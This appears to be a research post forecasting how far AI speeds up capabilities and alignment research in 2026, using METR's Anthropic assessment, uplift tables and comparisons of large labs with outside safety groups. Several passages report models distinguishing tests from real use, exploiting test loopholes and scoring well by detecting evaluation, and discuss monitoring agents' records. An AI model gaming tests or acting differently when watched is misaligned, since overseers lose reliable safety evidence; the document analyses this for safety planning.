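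METR's pilot question is still open. The two-year period has to end before 2029, so it has to begin by the start of 2027, and progress would have to average three times the old rate from then on. The events of 2026 support a higher probability than the experts' 20 per cent, but a doubling at one company in late 2026 would not be enough.

### A range for capabilities research

For mid-2026, a reasonable estimate of researcher uplift at a leading laboratory such as Anthropic is 2 to 2.8, within the wider range of 1.5 to 3 that is consistent with the company's code count. Assuming researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is 2.8 if the eightfold rise in code was all useful, and 2 if it was worth only a fourfold rise. Neither figure includes help with work other than coding.

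The table converts these figures into R&D speed-ups. The middle row uses Greenblatt's weight on labour.

| Weight on labour | Uplift of 1.5 | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.55 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The best estimate of the R&D speed-up for mid-2026 is therefore 1.5 to 1.8, although it could plausibly be as low as 1.3. The AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI had raised the output of AI research labour 1.7-fold, which would give a speed-up of 1.34.

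Evidence from later in the year suggests a larger speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

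The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

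METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that about 80 per cent of it is due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Adding 80 per cent of the additional 0.9 to 1 gives about the same figure, 1.72.

This is an estimate of overall AI progress, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.5 to 1.8 above. In Greenblatt's model, a third of progress comes from larger training runs, which AI does not speed up. For overall progress to be 1.72 times as fast, the other two-thirds must be about 2.1 times as fast. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other figures, then uses a labour weight of 0.55 to find the researcher uplift needed.

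| Acceleration found by METR | Part due to AI | Implied R&D speed-up | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.52 | 3.3 | 8.7 |

The main estimate implies an uplift of 3.8, close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, which the company considered too high. AI may have become more helpful by October, or labour may matter more than Greenblatt assumes. With a labour weight of 0.7, an uplift of about 2.8 would be enough to produce the same acceleration. The index may also overstate the acceleration.

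METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. The first explanation would favour the lower estimate. Even the higher estimate covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that progress on messier work may differ.

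Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR took no payment, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's own announcement, but readers still have to trust it.

Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In the private version, Anthropic said this kind of estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it might plausibly have passed a factor of 2.

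The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

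An R&D speed-up of 1.5 to 2.1 is a fair summary for Anthropic in autumn 2026. This range shouldn't be applied to every company, since Google reported no significant acceleration in October.

A similar investigation that found a near-doubling at a second company would justify raising the estimate, as would evidence that progress had sped up as much on tasks without clear answers. The estimate should fall if scores return to their old rate of growth while researchers keep using more AI, or if a company gives a new model to randomly chosen teams first and those teams make little more progress than the rest.

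AI assistance is only one source of growth in research inputs. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which alone would multiply research inputs by about 1.6 a year in Greenblatt's model. If compute grew eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, research inputs would be about five times as large, but AI assistance alone would only double them. Forecasters comparing predictions need to know whether each one includes this growth in compute.

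Predictions for 2027 and beyond depend on how quickly uplift grows. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the amount by which the uplift from AI coding exceeds 1. Suppose researcher uplift was 2.5 in mid-2026, so the excess was 1.5. If the excess doubles every year, uplift reaches 4 by mid-2027 and the R&D speed-up is 2.1. If it doubles every six months, uplift reaches 7 by then and the speed-up is 2.9.

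Longer-term forecasts differ even more. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* put near-complete automation about six years away. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up.

The second forecast uses newer evidence, but much of the change depends on METR's partly redacted report. When Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI had already sped up progress 1.2-fold in May, their model predicted a later date, because the speedup would have grown more slowly since then. They also could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This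 is a reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously, but a shortage of experimental compute might have little effect at today's uplift and still matter greatly at ten times that level.

### Why alignment research could gain more or less

Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. A forecast for alignment research therefore has to start from how the work differs from capabilities research.

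The amount of coding in alignment research varies widely. Researchers testing whether a model hides bad behaviour write scenarios, run the model on them thousands of times and analyse the answers, and an AI agent can help with each step. Researchers working out what it would mean for a very capable system to follow its developers' intentions mostly read, argue and write. If alignment researchers spend less time coding than capabilities researchers, they gain less from faster coding.

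Alignment research may also need less experimental compute, because researchers can run many experiments on a finished model instead of training a new one. Progress then depends more on labour, so the same researcher uplift produces a larger R&D speed-up. But some alignment methods change how a model is trained, and testing those at a realistic scale can take as much compute as capabilities research.

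The table shows how these differences could affect the R&D speed-up. The coding shares and alignment labour weights are assumptions, not measurements. The last two columns give the speed-up if useful code output rises fourfold or eightfold, using the same Cobb-Douglas formulas as before.

| Type of research | Share of time coding | Weight on labour | Four times the code | Eight times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
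| Capabilities | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.46 | 1.77 |
| Alignment, less coding and less compute | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| Alignment, equal coding and less compute | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.74 | 2.30 |
| Alignment, less coding and equal compute | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.26 | 1.41 |

Alignment research could therefore speed up by more or less than capabilities research. In these formulas, the field with the larger product of coding share and labour weight gains more. For capabilities research, this product is 0.5 times 0.55, or 0.275. If the labour weight in alignment research is 0.8, alignment gains more when alignment researchers spend more than about 34 per cent of their time coding.

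AI help with work other than coding could also change the comparison. Suppose AI makes that work 1.3 times as productive. In the eightfold case, the speed-up for capabilities research rises from 1.77 to 1.90. For alignment research with less coding and less compute, it rises from 1.65 to 1.91, because those researchers spend more of their time on other work. A modest improvement in AI's reading, planning and judgement would therefore be enough to close the gap between the two speed-ups.

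These calculations assume that researchers can recognise a good result. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. A better score usually means a better model in capabilities research, but in alignment research a model may score well either because it behaves as intended or because it has detected that it is being tested.

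Suppose a capabilities team and an alignment team each try 20 new methods a month, of which 2 work. Each team runs an initial test, which all the working methods pass. The capabilities test also passes 2 per cent of the methods that don't work, while the alignment test passes 20 per cent of them. AI then lets both teams try 40 methods a month, and someone spends two weeks checking each method that passes.

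| | Methods that pass | Share that really work | Weeks of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, before AI | 2.4 | 85% | 5 |
| Capabilities, with AI | 4.7 | 85% | 9 |
| Alignment, before AI | 5.6 | 36% | 11 |
| Alignment, with AI | 11.2 | 36% | 22 |

Both teams have doubled their output of candidate methods, but the alignment team now needs 11 more person-weeks of checking each month, compared with about 5 more for the capabilities team. If the alignment team cannot find people to do the checking, it will have to leave methods unchecked or adopt some that do not work.

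This problem may be getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, which makes safety testing less reliable. Better models might help researchers write more tests, but they might also be harder to test.

AI can also help with the checking. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed records of their work, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with people. AI tools can search those records for signs of misbehaviour. If they catch most failures, checking may become faster along with the rest of the work. But researchers would have to establish that the tools are reliable, especially if the checker and the model under test share weaknesses.

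Two of the tests described earlier, TasteVal's task on hostile prompts and Anthropic's test of choosing between safety proposals, involved safety research. Both scored the model against a clear standard, and neither measured how much faster a safety team works with AI, so they cannot show which row of the first table is most accurate.

One test suggests that AI models may have more difficulty judging and testing ideas than finding them. Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, METR gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, which METR estimated would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. These faults matter more in alignment research, where a wrong conclusion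 may not show up in any score.

For mid-2026, a reasonable range for the R&D speed-up of alignment researchers using the best models is 1.3x to 2.3x. This is wider than the range for capabilities research because it is less certain how much coding and compute alignment research involves. The lower half of the range seems more likely for work that is hard to check, and the upper half for work such as building and running automated tests.

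The difference between the two speed-ups matters because alignment researchers have to be ready before more capable models arrive. Suppose that, at the old pace, a dangerous model would arrive in three years and making it safe would take three years of alignment research. If capabilities research becomes 1.77 times as fast, and it alone sets the date, the model arrives in about 1.7 years. By then, alignment researchers working 1.65 times as fast will have done 2.8 years' worth of work, slightly less than they need. At 2.3 times the old speed, they will have done 3.9 years' worth and finished early.

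Even in the second case, governments would have 1.7 years instead of three to write rules for the model. Chan and colleagues warn that institutions may not speed up along with AI research. Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally would therefore still leave less time for everything else.

### Large laboratories, universities and small safety groups

The ranges above are for researchers who have the best models and enough computing power to use them. Many alignment researchers work at universities or small non-profit groups, which may have neither.

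The earlier tools narrowed some gaps between institutions and widened others. Kinect brought newcomers into motion sensing, while AlphaFold2 appealed most to structural biologists who were already productive.

AI assistants could narrow the gap as Kinect did, by doing difficult work cheaply. A small safety group may have good ideas but no engineers to build the software to test them. An AI agent can do some of that engineering for much less than an engineer's salary. At the average costs in TasteVal, $100,000 would pay for about 11 attempts at a research task by human experts, or about 350 by an AI model. A large laboratory already has engineers, so it may gain proportionally less from the same agent.

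The groups that gain most in this way would need researchers who can judge the agent's work and enough computing power to run experiments. They would resemble the middle-ranked universities that BITNET helped, where capable scientists had few colleagues and resources nearby. A group without experienced researchers or computing power may gain much less, just as free journals did little for institutions that lacked laboratories.

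There are also good reasons to expect the largest laboratories to move further ahead. They can use a new model before its release, run more copies of it, and test the ideas it generates on more chips. They also know which methods have already failed internally. Lorica reports that even METR, which worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

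Anthropic's code count gives a rough estimate of how much speed-up an outside safety group could lose by getting access to models late. Suppose the group's researchers spend half their time coding, and labour has a weight of 0.8. An eightfold rise in code, as at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, would speed up the group's R&D by a factor of 2.3. If the group were one quarter behind, with the first quarter's 5.8-fold rise, the factor would be 2.0. If it were two quarters behind, with a 2.5-fold rise, the factor would be 1.4. Part of Anthropic's gain came from learning to use the models, so earlier access alone might not close the whole gap.

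A constant delay also matters more when progress speeds up. If models are improving twice as fast as before, a group six months behind is missing what used to be a full year of progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a rapid acceleration, companies with only slightly less technical skill could end up with far less capable systems.

AI can help outside groups do more research and still widen the gap between them and large laboratories, for example if an outside group doubles its output while a large laboratory triples its own. In capabilities research, the gap between the largest laboratories and everyone else will probably widen, because early access to models and large amounts of compute matter. The outcome is less certain for alignment research that needs little compute. Among outside groups, those with skilled researchers and some compute will probably gain most.

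Safety teams at the large AI companies have the same early access to new models as capabilities teams, so alignment research may become more concentrated there. That would make it harder for outsiders to check the companies' conclusions. Companies could reduce this problem by giving outside safety groups new models as soon as their own staff start using them. In the example above, this would raise the group's speed-up from as little as 1.4 to as much as 2.3. That difference is larger than the difference in speed-up between alignment researchers who spend 30 per cent of their time coding and those who spend 50 per cent.
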